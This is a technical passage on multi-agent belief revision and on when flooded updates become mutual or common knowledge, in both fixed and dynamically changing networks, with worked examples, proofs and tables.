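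### Why larger groups recover more slowly

With reports alone, recovery on the ring slows from 400 steps to 950 as the group grows. Alshammari and Bennis attribute this to the diameter, which rises from 5 to 150. But the diameter grows by 145 steps while recovery takes 550 steps longer, so propagation can account for at most about a quarter of the slowdown.

The diameter explains even less on the small-world networks, where recovery time rises from 360 steps to 800 although the diameter grows only logarithmically. Even if there were no long-range links and each of the 300 agents were linked only to the two nearest agents on each side, the diameter would be only 75.

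The fast version's agents detect changes and gather evidence in the same way, and send the same number of messages, yet 300 of them on a ring recover in 410 steps. Most of the slowdown must therefore come from agents waiting for each other before they commit. Alshammari and Bennis describe this wait as one diameter long, but removing it on the small-world network of 300 agents saves 400 steps, which is many times the diameter.

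A likely cause is the evidence term in the budget, which lasts until the last detecting agent reports. The more agents there are, the later the slowest one tends to finish. If individual times follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of 10 agents takes an expected 2.9 times the mean, and the slowest of 300 takes 6.3 times. Going from 10 agents to 300 would therefore roughly double the delay. Recovery time on the ring, minus the diameter, also roughly doubles, from 395 steps to 800.

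The message counts partly fit this explanation. Each report crosses every link once, so 20 messages on a ring of 10 agents means 2 reports, while 54,000 on a ring of 300 means 180. On the small-world networks, the number of reports rises only from about 1 to about 22, yet recovery slows almost as much as on the rings, so late reports may not be the whole explanation. Separate times for detection, evidence gathering and propagation would settle the question, but Alshammari and Bennis don't give them.

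The larger groups also recover less completely. With reports alone, the average reward after recovery is 1.19 for 10 agents on a ring and 1.00 for 300. When 300 agents combine reports and averaging, they reach 1.20, so better rewards were available. Many of the 300 agents using reports alone were probably still choosing the wrong action when the group counted as recovered.

We can infer little from these results about a group in which only one agent can see the change. In the simulations, every agent sees it in its own rewards, so news rarely has to cross the whole network. This is how 300 agents on a ring of diameter 150 can recover in 150 steps, even though detection alone takes at least several. If only one of them could see the change, and needed 30 steps to detect it and 80 to gather evidence, the news would then need another 150 steps to cross the ring, for a total of 260.

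### Fast recovery or lasting beliefs

With a smaller margin, agents revise sooner but on weaker evidence, so they are more likely to be wrong and have to revise again. When Alshammari and Bennis increased the margin, agents took longer to recover but kept their new beliefs longer. At the largest margins, beliefs lasted until the simulation ended, so their measured duration was only the time left after recovery.

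To choose the margin $\eta$, they suggest maximising

$$p(\eta)\,\bigl(\delta-\Delta t(\eta)\bigr),$$

where $p(\eta)$ is the probability of adopting the right hypothesis, $\Delta t(\eta)$ is the recovery time, and $\delta$ is the minimum time between changes. This is roughly the number of steps that agents can expect to spend with a correct belief before the next change. Suppose changes are 1,000 steps apart and there are three possible margins:

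| Margin | Recovery time | Chance of being right | Expected steps with a correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 80% | 640 |
| Medium | 300 | 95% | 665 |
| Large | 450 | 99% | 545 |

The medium margin is best. If changes were only 600 steps apart, the small one would be, with 320 steps against 285 and 149.

The time allowed for recovery and the time the new belief must last must also fit together between changes. Alshammari and Bennis allow 550 steps for recovery and require the new belief to last at least 600 more, 1,150 in total. Their simulation has only 1,100 steps left after the change, so agents that recovered just before the deadline could not have held the new belief long enough.

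Discounting old rewards involves a similar trade-off. If agents multiply the weight of past rewards by 0.998 at every step, a reward loses half its weight after about 350 steps, so agents adapt slowly. With a factor of 0.990, this takes about 70 steps, so agents adapt faster but earn less once they have adapted, because they overreact to recent noise. The reporting scheme largely avoids this trade-off, since agents discard what they have learned only when they have evidence of a change.

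### Everyone can believe the wrong thing

Alshammari and Bennis use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably, and describe the result of their scheme as mutual knowledge. But knowledge in the sense used so far implies truth, and the winning hypothesis may be false, so the scheme produces only mutual *belief*. The agent with the largest lead may have been unlucky, or the true hypothesis may not have been on the list. An agent that deliberately exaggerated its lead would also win.

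It does not claim to produce common knowledge or common belief. A robot that has adopted "the bridge is down" may not be able to rule out that a stronger report for "faulty scanner" is already on its way to the others.

### Having evidence and acting on it

In the scheme above, an agent revises its belief once it has the winning report. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* separates receiving a report from revising a belief. Each agent has a contract, published in advance, that lists in order of priority which kinds of evidence permit which changes of belief. A fallback rule applies when no condition holds. A program called a router stores the agents' official beliefs, checks the evidence and carries out the contract.

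In the paper's example, an agent gives a news claim a 60% chance of being true. Another agent tells it that everyone agrees the claim is false, but offers no evidence. The fallback rule moves the agent's belief a tenth of the way towards 50%, to 59%. When verified evidence against the claim then arrives, the contract divides the odds by 4, and the belief falls to 26.5%.

The main theorem on networks assumes flooding, a router that applies the contracts correctly, and contracts that consider only verified evidence. It has two parts:

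- The diameter determines when every agent is sure to *hold* all the evidence, as with any flooded update. Simulated flooding took exactly $D$ rounds in every network tested, including rings, stars and grids.
- What agents *believe* at a given time depends on their contracts, their initial beliefs, where the evidence started, and which agents can reach which others by walks of each length. A walk follows at least one link and may visit the same agent twice.

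So two networks can have the same diameter while their agents end up with different beliefs. Agents in the same network can also disagree even when they all hold the same evidence. For example, every agent in the earlier six-agent network starts with the contract from the news example and a belief of 60%, and evidence against the claim starts at D. In the version of flooding used here, agents resend everything they hold in every round, and the contract applies each time evidence arrives. By time 5, which equals the diameter, every agent holds the evidence, but their beliefs differ widely.

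| Agent | Rounds in which the evidence arrived | Belief that the claim is true at time 5 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 56% |
| C | 1 | 25% |
| B | 2 | 8% |
| A | 3 | 2% |
| F | 4 | 0.6% |
| E | 5 | 0.1% |

E has lowered its belief five times because of a single piece of evidence. D, which had the evidence first, still thinks the claim is probably true, because its contract responds only to incoming messages. D's own evidence returns to it in round 6, one more than the network's diameter. A contract can prevent both problems by counting each piece of evidence once and including evidence the agent already holds. Six agents with the same initial belief would then agree at time 5.

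Routers can add delays. If a router fails to recognise valid evidence with probability $q$ in each round, the agent waits $1/(1-q)$ rounds on average before it can revise. With $q=0.8$, the average wait is 5 rounds, the same time the evidence takes to cross the six-agent network.

Stricter contracts can block correct revisions altogether. In a simulation with 400 trials, 25 agents in a random network started out mostly wrong about a yes-or-no question. Five of them each held one piece of evidence, which had a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. After eight rounds, the evidence had reached every agent in all but one trial. By then, 92% of agents were right if their contracts required three pieces with the same label, compared with 51% if the contracts required five. All five labels agree 33% of the time, so in most trials the agents who needed five matching pieces could never revise.

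The stricter contract didn't protect against shared errors either. When one error affected all five labels, about 84% of agents were right under each contract, because five matching labels satisfy both even when all are wrong.

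## When the same number of rounds is enough for common knowledge

If every robot could work out in which round the last of them hears about the bridge, they could all agree to stop in that round. Flooding lets agents work this out without extra messages if they know enough about the network and one another. The update is then common knowledge as soon as everyone has it.

### The proof

Suppose that the following conditions hold in every run of the system, which makes them common knowledge:

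1. The agents share a clock.
2. The network has the same links in every run.
3. Every agent floods each update that it discovers or receives, and never sends a false one.
4. Every message takes exactly one round to arrive.
5. Every copy of an update states at which agent and at what time the update started.

Suppose agent $s$, whose eccentricity is $e$, issues an update at time $t$, and let $\varphi$ be the fact that it did so. Agents discover only what is true, so $\varphi$ implies the update is true. Then $\varphi$ becomes common knowledge at exactly time $t+e$, in the same round as it becomes mutual knowledge.

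In every run where $\varphi$ holds, flooding gives every agent a copy by time $t+e$. Copies with this origin and time exist only in runs where $\varphi$ holds, so any agent that has one knows $\varphi$. In every run, therefore, the following is true at time $t+e$:

$$\varphi \;\Rightarrow\; E\varphi.$$

The higher levels follow by induction. Suppose that $\varphi\Rightarrow E^k\varphi$ at time $t+e$ in every run, and take a run where $\varphi$ holds. Each agent knows $\varphi$, so $\varphi$ holds in every run that agent can't tell from this one. By assumption, $E^k\varphi$ holds in those runs too, so the agent knows $E^k\varphi$. This is true of every agent, so $E^{k+1}\varphi$ holds.

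Every line from a run where $s$ issued the update leads to another such run, so no chain of lines starting there reaches a run where $s$ issued nothing.

Common knowledge can't come before $t+e$, because even mutual knowledge takes until then. The proof requires only that $s$ can reach everyone, not that the network be strongly connected.

Ben-Zvi and Moses (2018), in *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination*, state the general rule behind this induction. If everyone knows both $\varphi$ and $\psi$ whenever $\varphi$ holds, then $\psi$ is common knowledge whenever $\varphi$ holds. Checking one level of knowledge therefore establishes infinitely many, but the check must cover every run of the system, not just the actual one.

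### Why nobody needs to reply

In a version of the three-robot example without the link C→A, all three robots know that the link is missing. A discovers at time 0 that the bridge is down and tells B and C, but neither can ever send A a reply. All three can still stop together at time 1, because B and C have the news by then in every run where A makes this discovery at time 0. A can already work this out when it sends the messages, so a reply would only confirm it.

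Even the operator's three private messages would have been enough if it had been common knowledge among the robots that the operator always writes to all three in the same round and that the messages always arrive.

Ben-Zvi and Moses (2013) stress in *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* that no acknowledgement is necessary when messages have a guaranteed arrival time. Waiting for one can also be slow. In the six-agent network, an update from A takes three rounds to reach D, and a reply would take another three.

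When agents share a clock and delivery is guaranteed, separate messages between pairs of them can give the whole group common knowledge of a fact, largely because of the clock. *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* (Apt, Witzel and Zvesper, 2009) proves that in a model where messages have no times attached, a group can gain common knowledge of a fact only through a message addressed to the whole group, like Betty's joint email to Fred and Barney.

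### Six agents again

In the six-agent network, an update that A issues at time $t$ is common knowledge at $t+3$, and one that D issues is common knowledge at $t+5$. The agents can agree in advance to act at the update's timestamp plus the eccentricity of its source, which each agent can look up on its own copy of the map.

A's update becomes common knowledge in smaller groups first. At $t+1$ it is already common knowledge between A and B, because both have it by then in every run where A issues it. At $t+2$ it is common knowledge among A, B, C and E. Ben-Zvi (2011), in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, remarks that a flooded message becomes common knowledge to a growing set of agents, and typically to all of them after a time equal to the diameter. The diameter is the exact time for updates from C, D or E, but it is two rounds too long for updates from A or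 B.

Now suppose the agents don't have the map and know only that the diameter is at most 5, for instance because it is common knowledge that there are six agents and that the network is strongly connected. The proof still works with 5 in place of $e$, so any update is common knowledge by $t+5$. For A's update, this is also the earliest possible time. C receives the update from B at $t+2$, just as it would in the ring without the shortcut, and hears nothing more about it. In that ring, F would not have the update until $t+5$. So although everyone has A's update at $t+3$, C doesn't know this until $t+5$.

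### Dropping one condition at a time

Suppose that A issues an update in the six-agent network. Every agent forwards it, every message arrives in one round, and everyone has a copy at $t+3$, but the agents can no longer take one of the conditions for granted. For each condition, the table gives the lowest level of knowledge that fails at $t+3$.

| What the agents can't take for granted | First level to fail | Reason |
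|---|---|---|
| A shared clock | $E^2$ | If A can't count rounds, it can't tell $t+3$ from $t+1$, when only A and B had the update |
| The links | $E^2$ | C can't rule out the plain ring, where E and F don't have it yet |
| That agents forward updates | $E^2$ | A can't tell whether B passed it on |
| That agents send only true updates | $E$ | D has a copy, but the update might be false |
| That messages arrive in one round | $E^2$ | C can't tell whether its message reached D |
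| The origin and time on each copy | $E^2$ | D can't rule out that C made the discovery at $t+2$, in which case only C and D have it |

If something actually goes wrong, such as a lost message, $E$ itself can fail.

An agent that knows an update's origin can work out when it started by subtracting the agent's distance from the origin from the arrival time, so leaving out only the time causes no delay. Leaving out only the origin delays common knowledge of A's update by two rounds. F receives the update from E at $t+3$, and would have received it from E in the same round if it had started at C. An update from C takes five rounds to reach B, so F can't be sure until $t+5$ that B has it.

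Without either of them, the update never becomes common knowledge, as long as any agent might make the discovery at any time. Suppose A makes the discovery at time $t$. D can't rule out that C made it at $t+2$. If C had, B would have received the update from A at $t+7$, and B couldn't have ruled out that A made the discovery at $t+6$. Repeating these two steps moves the discovery six rounds later each time, until it is so recent that some agents haven't heard of it, no matter how long ago it really happened.

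How deeply the agents know the conditions also matters. Suppose an operator privately sends each agent a correct map, and the other conditions are common knowledge. At $t+3$, everyone has the update and knows from the map that everyone else has it, so $E^2$ holds. But an agent may not know that the others have maps, so $E^3$ can fail. In general, if the agents know the map to level $E^k$, they know the update to at least level $E^{k+1}$ at $t+3$. The induction is the same as before, except that each step uses one level of knowledge about the map.

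Designers usually avoid this problem by giving every agent the same program and assuming that this is common knowledge. Gonczarowski (2012) makes this assumption explicitly in *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System*.

### When messages may arrive early

Many real links guarantee only that a message arrives within some time limit. Suppose that each link in the six-agent network delivers a message in one to three rounds, and that this is common knowledge. D issues an update at time $t$. The update has to cross at most five links to reach any agent, so it reaches everyone by $t+15$. By the same proof as before, it is common knowledge by then.

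Now suppose that every message happens to arrive after one round. Everyone has the update at $t+5$, but it isn't common knowledge until $t+12$, even if the agents tell each other everything they know in every round. Common knowledge comes seven rounds after mutual knowledge, although nothing has gone wrong and the agents know all the rules, because they need time to find out how quickly messages between the others arrived.

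The communication that nested knowledge requires helps explain the 12. Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, proved what is required when messages can take arbitrarily long and the event is spontaneous, meaning that no agent can predict it. An agent elsewhere can learn of such an event only through a chain of messages that begins where the event happened, after it happened. For agent 3 to know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows of the event, the chain has to pass through agent 1 and then agent 2 before it reaches agent 3. It may also pass through other agents.

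Ben-Zvi proves that adding a shared clock doesn't change this if delivery times have no upper limit. Each further level of knowledge about another agent then needs at least one more message, so no finite time is enough for common knowledge.

### Centipedes

When message delivery has a time limit, an agent can learn about another agent without receiving a message from it. Ben-Zvi and Moses show in *Beyond Lamport's happened-before* how the passage of time can replace confirmation.

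Ben-Zvi gives the example of a frozen bank account. Bob, at headquarters, will unfreeze the account as soon as he hears that Charlie has made a deposit. Alice holds a cheque from Charlie and will pay a fine if she tries to cash it too early. Charlie makes the deposit on day $t$ and writes to Alice, to Bob and to Bob's supervisor, Susan. His letter to Bob may take up to 10 days. Alice gets hers on day $t+4$, but if she hears nothing else, she has to wait until day $t+10$ to cash the cheque.

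Susan gets her letter on day $t+3$ and immediately writes to both Bob and Alice. Her letters to Bob take at most four days, so he is certain to know of the deposit by day $t+7$. Susan's letter reaches Alice on day $t+8$, and Alice can then cash the cheque at once, although she has heard nothing from Bob.

A missing message can also convey an update. In another version, Susan writes to Alice every day until she hears of a deposit. She hears of one on day $t+2$ and stops writing. By day $t+7$, the letter that Susan would have sent on day $t+2$ is overdue, so Alice knows that Susan has heard of the deposit and that Bob must have heard from Susan by day $t+6$. Alice can then cash the cheque without having received any letter about the deposit.

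Write $(i,t)$ for agent $i$ at time $t$. Ben-Zvi describes such cases with two relations:

- $(i,t)\rightsquigarrow(j,t')$ means that information could have passed from $i$ at time $t$ to $j$ by time $t'$ in the actual run, through messages or through silences like Susan's.
- $(i,t)\dashrightarrow(j,t')$ means that information that $i$ sends at time $t$ is certain to reach $j$ by time $t'$ in every run, if the agents in between pass it on. This holds when $t+\delta(i,j)\le t'$, where $\delta(i,j)$ is the smallest total of the time limits along any path from $i$ to $j$.

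Suppose that a spontaneous event happens at $(i_0,t)$, and that at time $t'$ agent $i_k$ knows that $i_{k-1}$ knows that … $i_1$ knows of it. Ben-Zvi proves that the run must then contain a chain

$$(i_0,t)=\theta_0\rightsquigarrow\theta_1\rightsquigarrow\cdots\rightsquigarrow\theta_k=(i_k,t')$$

in which $\theta_h\dashrightarrow(i_h,t')$ for every $h$ from 1 to $k-1$. He calls this pattern a centipede. The chain is its body and the guarantees are its legs. In the bank example, the body goes from Charlie on day $t$ through Susan on day $t+3$ to Alice on day $t+8$, and the single leg goes from Susan to Bob. If delivery times have no upper limit, a guarantee can't connect two different agents, so the body itself has to pass through every agent on the list. This is Chandy and Misra's theorem again.

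The proof uses a run that $i_k$ can't rule out, in which every message $i_k$ has no information about takes as long as the limits allow. If there is no centipede, one of the other agents in that run doesn't know what it is supposed to know.

### Brooms

Common knowledge among a group requires a simpler pattern, in which a single agent at a single time supplies all the guarantees. There must be some $\theta$ with

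$$(i_0,t)\rightsquigarrow\theta \quad\text{and}\quad \theta\dashrightarrow(i,t') \text{ for every agent } i \text{ in the group.}$$

In other words, some agent must have heard of the event early enough that its messages are certain to reach everyone by time $t'$. Ben-Zvi and Moses call this pattern a broom. The thesis calls it a centibroom, but Ben-Zvi and Moses now use that name for a centipede with a broom in place of each leg. Groups need that larger pattern to act one after another, with everyone in a group acting at once.

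Ben-Zvi derives the broom from the centipede with the pigeonhole principle. If a group of $g$ agents has common knowledge of an event $d$ rounds after it happened, then all nested statements about the group's knowledge of the event are true, however long they are. One such statement goes through the whole group in the same order $d+1$ times. It has $g(d+1)$ knowledge operators, so there is a centipede with that many places in its body after the starting point. Each move along the body to a different agent or time takes at least one round, so at most $d+1$ different points can fill those places. Some point must therefore fill at least $g$ places in a row. Its legs go to $g$ consecutive agents on the list, which make up the whole group, so that point is the $\theta$ of a broom.

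A broom is necessary under any protocol, and it is sufficient if every agent sends its complete history to all its out-neighbours in every round. In every run where the agent at $\theta$ has heard of the event by then, everyone knows by $t'$ that it has. The induction from the central proof then shows that the event is common knowledge by $t'$.

The broom explains the delay in the six-agent example, where a message can take up to three rounds to cross a link but every message actually takes one. Any agent that receives D's update could be the one that supplies the guarantees.

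| Agent | Has D's update at | Longest time to reach everyone | Common knowledge by |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | $t$ | 15 | $t+15$ |
| E | $t+1$ | 15 | $t+16$ |
| F | $t+2$ | 12 | $t+14$ |
| A | $t+3$ | 9 | $t+12$ |
| B | $t+4$ | 9 | $t+13$ |
| C | $t+5$ | 15 | $t+20$ |

A offers the earliest guarantee, so the update becomes common knowledge at $t+12$. If every message always takes exactly one round, relaying has no such advantage, because the distance from the source to a relay plus the relay's eccentricity is at least the source's eccentricity. The best $\theta$ is then the source itself, which gives $t+e$ again.

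Agents can find the earliest common time without sending complete histories. Ben-Zvi and Moses give a protocol for recording every agent's state at the same instant, and the same method works for other simultaneous actions. The source proposes the current time plus the longest its messages could take to reach everyone. Each agent that receives a proposal makes the same calculation for itself and floods its own time if that is earlier. Everyone then acts at the earliest time they have received. In the example, D proposes $t+15$, F lowers it to $t+14$, and A lowers it to $t+12$. Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that no protocol lets the agents act sooner in any run with the same delays.

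### Two newspapers and a secret

Another of Ben-Zvi's examples shows how the levels of knowledge differ. WikiLeaks expects to obtain a state secret at some unpredictable time and has promised it to *The New York Times* and *El País*. The papers must publish at the same moment or not at all. WikiLeaks timestamps its messages, which take at most 3 time units to reach the *Times* and at most 10 to reach *El País*.

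Suppose first that WikiLeaks obtains the secret at time $t$ and writes only to the two papers. The *Times* hears at $t+3$ and *El País* at $t+5$. Both then know the secret, and *El País* knows that the *Times* knows, because the message to the *Times* can't take longer than 3. But the *Times* can't tell that the message to *El País* arrived early. It has to allow for the full 10, so the secret becomes common knowledge only at $t+10$.

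In a different run, WikiLeaks also informs a middleman, who writes to both papers. WikiLeaks's messages to the papers have both arrived by $t+3$, so the secret is mutual knowledge. By $t+7$, the *Times* can work out from the middleman's message that *El País* has heard the secret, and each paper knows that the other knows it.

They still can't publish, because *El País* can't be sure that the middleman's message has reached New York. If it hasn't, the *Times* must still allow for a message reaching *El País* as late as $t+10$. So *El País* doesn't know that the *Times* knows that *El País* knows, and $E^3$ fails. The secret becomes common knowledge only at $t+9$, when the middleman's messages are certain to have reached both papers. The middleman saves them one time unit, but they still have to wait six units after both have the story.

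### Acting at different times

A group that doesn't need to act simultaneously may not have to wait for common knowledge in the usual sense. In the six-agent network with exact one-round delivery, suppose B only has to act one round after A, C and E two rounds after A, and D and F three rounds after A. Each can then act as soon as it receives A's update. Ben-Zvi and Moses show that fixed gaps like these require a version of common knowledge in which each agent has its own time. The legs of the corresponding broom end at different times.

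If the gap is limited in only one direction, it may not be obvious who has to know about whom. In one of their examples, a customer signs a contract after Charlie has deposited some money, and a supplier must deliver no more than five days after the signing. The customer has to know about the supplier, and sign no earlier than five days before the delivery. The supplier can't wait to hear about the signing, because the news could take a week to arrive.

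Gonczarowski allows a separate time limit in each direction for every pair of agents. For example, server A may have to update within 100 milliseconds of server B, while B has to update within 300 milliseconds of A. He gives a protocol that is optimal for any set of limits the agents can meet.

### How many levels are enough

Agents that send their complete histories in every round can't climb the levels of knowledge one by one for ever. Ben-Zvi proves that if such a group has $g$ agents and $d$ rounds have passed since a spontaneous event, then

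$$E^{(d-1)(g-1)+2} \text{ already implies common knowledge of the event.}$$

One round after the event, $E^2$ is enough for common knowledge in a group of any size. For six agents after three rounds, $E^{12}$ is enough. The proof refines the pigeonhole argument. If the source can't supply the guarantees itself, only the $d-1$ times strictly between the event and the present remain. With this many levels of $E$, one point in the body of the centipede must again have legs to the whole group.

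The number can't be smaller, because for every $d$ and every $g$ greater than 1, Ben-Zvi constructs a network and a run in which the group has all but the last of these levels and still lacks common knowledge.

Other protocols have no such limit. Ben-Zvi describes a source that holds a private whole number $k$ and whose messages to agents 0 and 1 always arrive in one round. When an event occurs, the source reports it to both agents, sending agent 0 whichever of $k$ and $k-1$ is even and agent 1 the odd one. If $k=0$, agent 1 gets no message.

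Suppose $k=3$. Agent 1 gets 3 and agent 0 gets 2. Agent 0 can't tell whether $k$ is 3 or 2. If $k$ were 2, agent 1 would have got 1 and couldn't tell whether $k$ was 2 or 1. If $k$ were 1, agent 0 would have got 0 and couldn't rule out that $k$ was 0 and that agent 1 had heard nothing. So $E^3$ holds after one round but $E^4$ does not. With $k=1{,}000$, two messages give the agents a thousand levels of knowledge in one round, but not common knowledge. If the source always reported the event to both agents, without the numbers, they would have common knowledge after the same round.

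## When the agents do not know the network, or it changes

Agents that don't know the network's layout can't work out when everyone has an update, but they can ask for confirmation. Suppose A issues an update at time 0 in the six-agent network. All six agents know who belongs to the group, but none can bound how long news takes to cross it. Each agent therefore floods a confirmation as soon as it has the update. Every message in fact takes one round.

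| Agent | Has the update at | Its confirmation reaches A at |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 6 |
| E | 2 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 4 |

Everyone has the update at time 3, but A doesn't know this until time 6. In general, an update from $s$ takes $d(s,v)$ rounds to reach $v$, and the confirmation takes $d(v,s)$ rounds to come back. Neither distance exceeds the diameter $D$, so the source has every confirmation by time $2D$. If all links are two-way, the two distances are equal, and a source whose eccentricity is $D$ has to wait $2D$ rounds. One-way links can make the wait shorter relative to the diameter. In the six-agent network, $2D$ is 10, but no round trip takes more than 6 rounds, because a message that goes once around the ring returns to its source.

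The other agents don't share A's certainty at time 6, so it is not common knowledge. The confirmations from E and F don't reach D until time 7, so at time 6 D doesn't know that everyone has the update. A can flood a second message saying that all the confirmations are in. This message reaches everyone by time 9, and its last confirmations reach A at time 12. The agents can repeat this forever, but each exchange adds only finitely many levels of knowledge, so without a time limit the update never becomes common knowledge.

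With a time limit, the agents don't need the confirmations. When it was common knowledge that no update takes more than five rounds, A's update became common knowledge at time 5, one round before A would have all its confirmations.

### Links that change every round

*Coordinated Consensus in Dynamic Networks* (Kuhn, Moses and Oshman, 2011) studies agents whose network can change every round, so even an accurate map would soon be out of date. The agents share a clock, and each has a unique name and an initial value, such as 0 or 1. In every round, each agent broadcasts a message without knowing who will receive it. An imaginary adversary then chooses the links for that round. It can replace all the links from the previous round, but the new links must be two-way and keep the network connected.

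When the network changes between rounds, its diameter in any one round is a poor guide to how fast an update spreads. Oshman gives the example of a star whose hub changes every round. With five agents, numbered 0 to 4, an update from agent 0 spreads as follows.

| Round | Hub | Agents with the update afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 4 | all five |

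The diameter is 2 in every round, but the update takes four rounds to reach everyone. Each new hub receives the update and then moves to the edge of the star, where it can pass the update only to the next hub. The dynamic diameter is the number of rounds within which every agent is sure to influence every other, whatever the starting round. It is 4 here and would be 999 for 1,000 agents, though the diameter in each round would still be 2.

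The same thing can happen with one-way links. *Fast Consensus under Eventually Stabilizing Message Adversaries* (Schwarz, Winkler and Schmid, 2015) describes five agents in which a source sends only to a relay, and the relay sends to the other three. If a different agent acts as the relay each round, one agent can still lack the source's news after three rounds, although it was never more than two links from the source.

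The dynamic diameter of $n$ agents is at most $n-1$ if the network is connected in every round. Until every agent has the update, some link joins an agent that has it to one that doesn't, so at least one more agent gets it each round. The dynamic diameter can be much smaller in better-connected networks. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and in every round any set of up to 500 has links to at least half as many agents outside it. The set of agents with the update then grows by at least half each round, so it passes 500 within 16 rounds. By the same argument, more than 500 agents can get news to any given recipient within the next 16 rounds. Each set contains more than half the agents, so the two overlap and the dynamic diameter is at most 32.

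### How an agent can tell that it has heard from everyone

An agent that doesn't know how many others there are can still find out when it has heard from all of them. It keeps one list of every agent whose state at time 0 could have influenced it through some chain of messages, and a second list of every agent whose state at time 1 could have. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the agent knows it has heard from everyone exactly when the two lists are the same.

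To see why, suppose the lists match but leave someone out. The network was connected in round 1, so a link in that round joined some agent $w$ outside the list to some agent $v$ on it. By time 1, $v$ had heard from $w$. Anyone who knows $v$'s state at time 1 has also heard from $w$, so $w$ should have been on the first list.

If $v$ is on the first list but not the second, the agent has heard only what $v$ knew before any messages arrived. So any number of further agents could be linked to $v$ and to nobody else.

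Oshman's version of the test also covers one-way links, as long as the network is strongly connected in every round. In the six-agent network, A has heard from all the others by time 4, but all it knows about C is its initial state, so A can't rule out that C has a neighbour that no one else has. At time 5, A learns whom C heard from in round 1, and the lists match.

If the dynamic diameter is $D$, every agent's lists match by time $D+1$. An earlier algorithm for the same problem always took a number of rounds proportional to $n$, even when information spread quickly. The new test requires long messages, because agents pass on lists of names, and it works only if agents have names. *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks* (2022) proves that agents without names or a leader may need at least $2n-6$ rounds (194 for 100 agents) to find the average of their initial values, even if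 they know $n$ to within one.

Agents often have to wait this long just to agree on a value. In the consensus problem, all agents must settle on the same value, and at least one of them must have started with it. Suppose the agents' best upper bound on $n$ is at least twice the true number, and they do nothing with names except compare them. Kuhn and colleagues prove that in at least one of two cases, when everyone starts with 0 or when everyone starts with 1, no agent can decide before it has heard from everyone.

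Otherwise, in some group where every agent starts with 0, an agent would decide without having heard from some agent $v_0$, and in some group where every agent starts with 1, an agent would decide without having heard from some agent $v_1$. If a single link between $v_0$ and $v_1$ joins the two groups, these two agents can't detect the change before they decide, so one still chooses 0 and the other still chooses 1.

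A better bound on $n$ can make waiting unnecessary. If 100 agents know that there are 100 of them, each can settle on the majority value as soon as it has heard 51 copies of it.

### Why common knowledge takes n − 1 rounds

Kuhn and colleagues' main theorem is that no agent's initial value becomes common knowledge before time $n-1$ if the agents know $n$, or before time $n$ if they don't. This is true in every run, even if the links never change and the diameter is 1. The only exceptions are facts that were common knowledge from the start.

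Both limits are exact if the agents send their complete histories. If they know $n$, every agent is guaranteed to have every initial value by time $n-1$, and the induction used for known networks then shows that the values are common knowledge. If they don't know $n$, every agent's lists are guaranteed to match by time $n$. In every run with at most $n$ agents, everyone therefore knows the size of the group and all its values by then, which makes them common knowledge.

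The smallest interesting case has three robots, all linked to each other in round 1. If A has discovered that the bridge is down, all three know it at time 1. But they don't all know that everyone knows it ($E^2$ fails), as when B was unsure of the map, because B can't yet tell whether A and C were linked. The update is common knowledge at time 2.

For more agents, the proof builds a longer chain of runs, each of which some agent can't tell from the next. The aim is to reach a run in which agent $x$ could have started with a different value and some agent $u$ would not have noticed by time $n-2$. The adversary's freedom to rearrange links makes it possible to hide $x$'s value from $u$:

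1. In round 1, choose another agent $w$ and link it to everyone. The network now stays connected whatever happens to the other links.
2. Cut all of $x$'s links except the one to $w$. After round 1, only $x$ and $w$ can know anything about $x$'s value.
3. In round 2, treat $x$ and $w$ as the set to hide. Link a new agent to everyone and cut all links from the hidden set to anyone else. Now three agents can know.
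4. Continue in the same way, adding one agent to the hidden set each round.

After $n-2$ rounds, the hidden set contains $n-1$ agents, everyone except $u$. The value of $x$ can then change without $u$ noticing. One more round would add $u$ to the set, so the method stops working at time $n-1$.

These changes can't all happen at once, because the situations before and after each step of the chain must look the same to at least one agent. Before adding or cutting a link, the proof uses the same method over the remaining rounds to hide the two agents at the link's ends from a third. For a link in round 1, this means hiding two agents from time 1 onwards, the most that the remaining rounds allow. The chain can be extremely long, but any finite chain is enough to prevent common knowledge.

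If the agents don't know $n$, the method can hide one agent's state at time 1 from another agent until time $n-1$. As in the test, the second agent can't rule out extra agents beyond the first until it learns that state, so the agents need another round.

Agents who don't know $n$ can act simultaneously at time $t$ only if $n\le t$, so when they can do so, they learn that $t$ is an upper bound on $n$. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that acting simultaneously is as hard as computing such a bound.

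### A hundred agents who are all linked

Suppose 100 agents know how many of them there are but not how they are linked, and every agent is in fact linked to every other in every round. After one round, everyone knows all 100 initial values, but the values become common knowledge only after 99 rounds.

In round 2, each agent learns whom the others heard from in round 1, so everyone knows that everyone has the values. If the agents send complete histories, they gain at least one level of knowledge in every round, and by time 98 they have at least $E^{98}$. This still isn't enough for them to act together, because after each round they don't yet know which links the others had in that round.

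A long period of stability wouldn't help either. If the same 100 agents had been fully linked for a year and one of them made a discovery today, the news would still take 99 rounds to become common knowledge, because the links could change at any moment. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this possibility of change, which causes the same delay even if the links never change.

What the agents can take for granted makes an enormous difference:

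| What is common knowledge about the links | Initial values become common knowledge at |
|---|---|
| All 100 agents are linked in every round | 1 |
| The links never change, but nobody has the map | 2 |
| The network is connected in every round | 99 |

The first row follows from the proof for known networks. More generally, if it is common knowledge that the dynamic diameter is at most $d$, the values are common knowledge by time $d$.

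The second row applies when agents can learn the map once and rely on it afterwards. In a fixed, strongly connected network of diameter $D$, each agent notes whom it hears from in round 1 and floods this list. By time $D+1$, everyone has all the lists and can tell that none are missing. This happens in every run with the same map, so the map and the initial values are common knowledge by then. Starting without the map therefore delays common knowledge only slightly if the links are certain to stay the same.

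Agents can act simultaneously in a fixed network even if they have too little memory to store a map. In the firing squad problem, one agent receives a signal and all must then "fire" in the same round. Each agent has a fixed number of internal states, however large the network is, so it can't count the others. *The Wake Up and Report Problem is Time-Equivalent to the Firing Squad* credits Even, Litman and Winkler with a protocol that takes on the order of $N^2$ rounds in any strongly connected directed network of $N$ agents.

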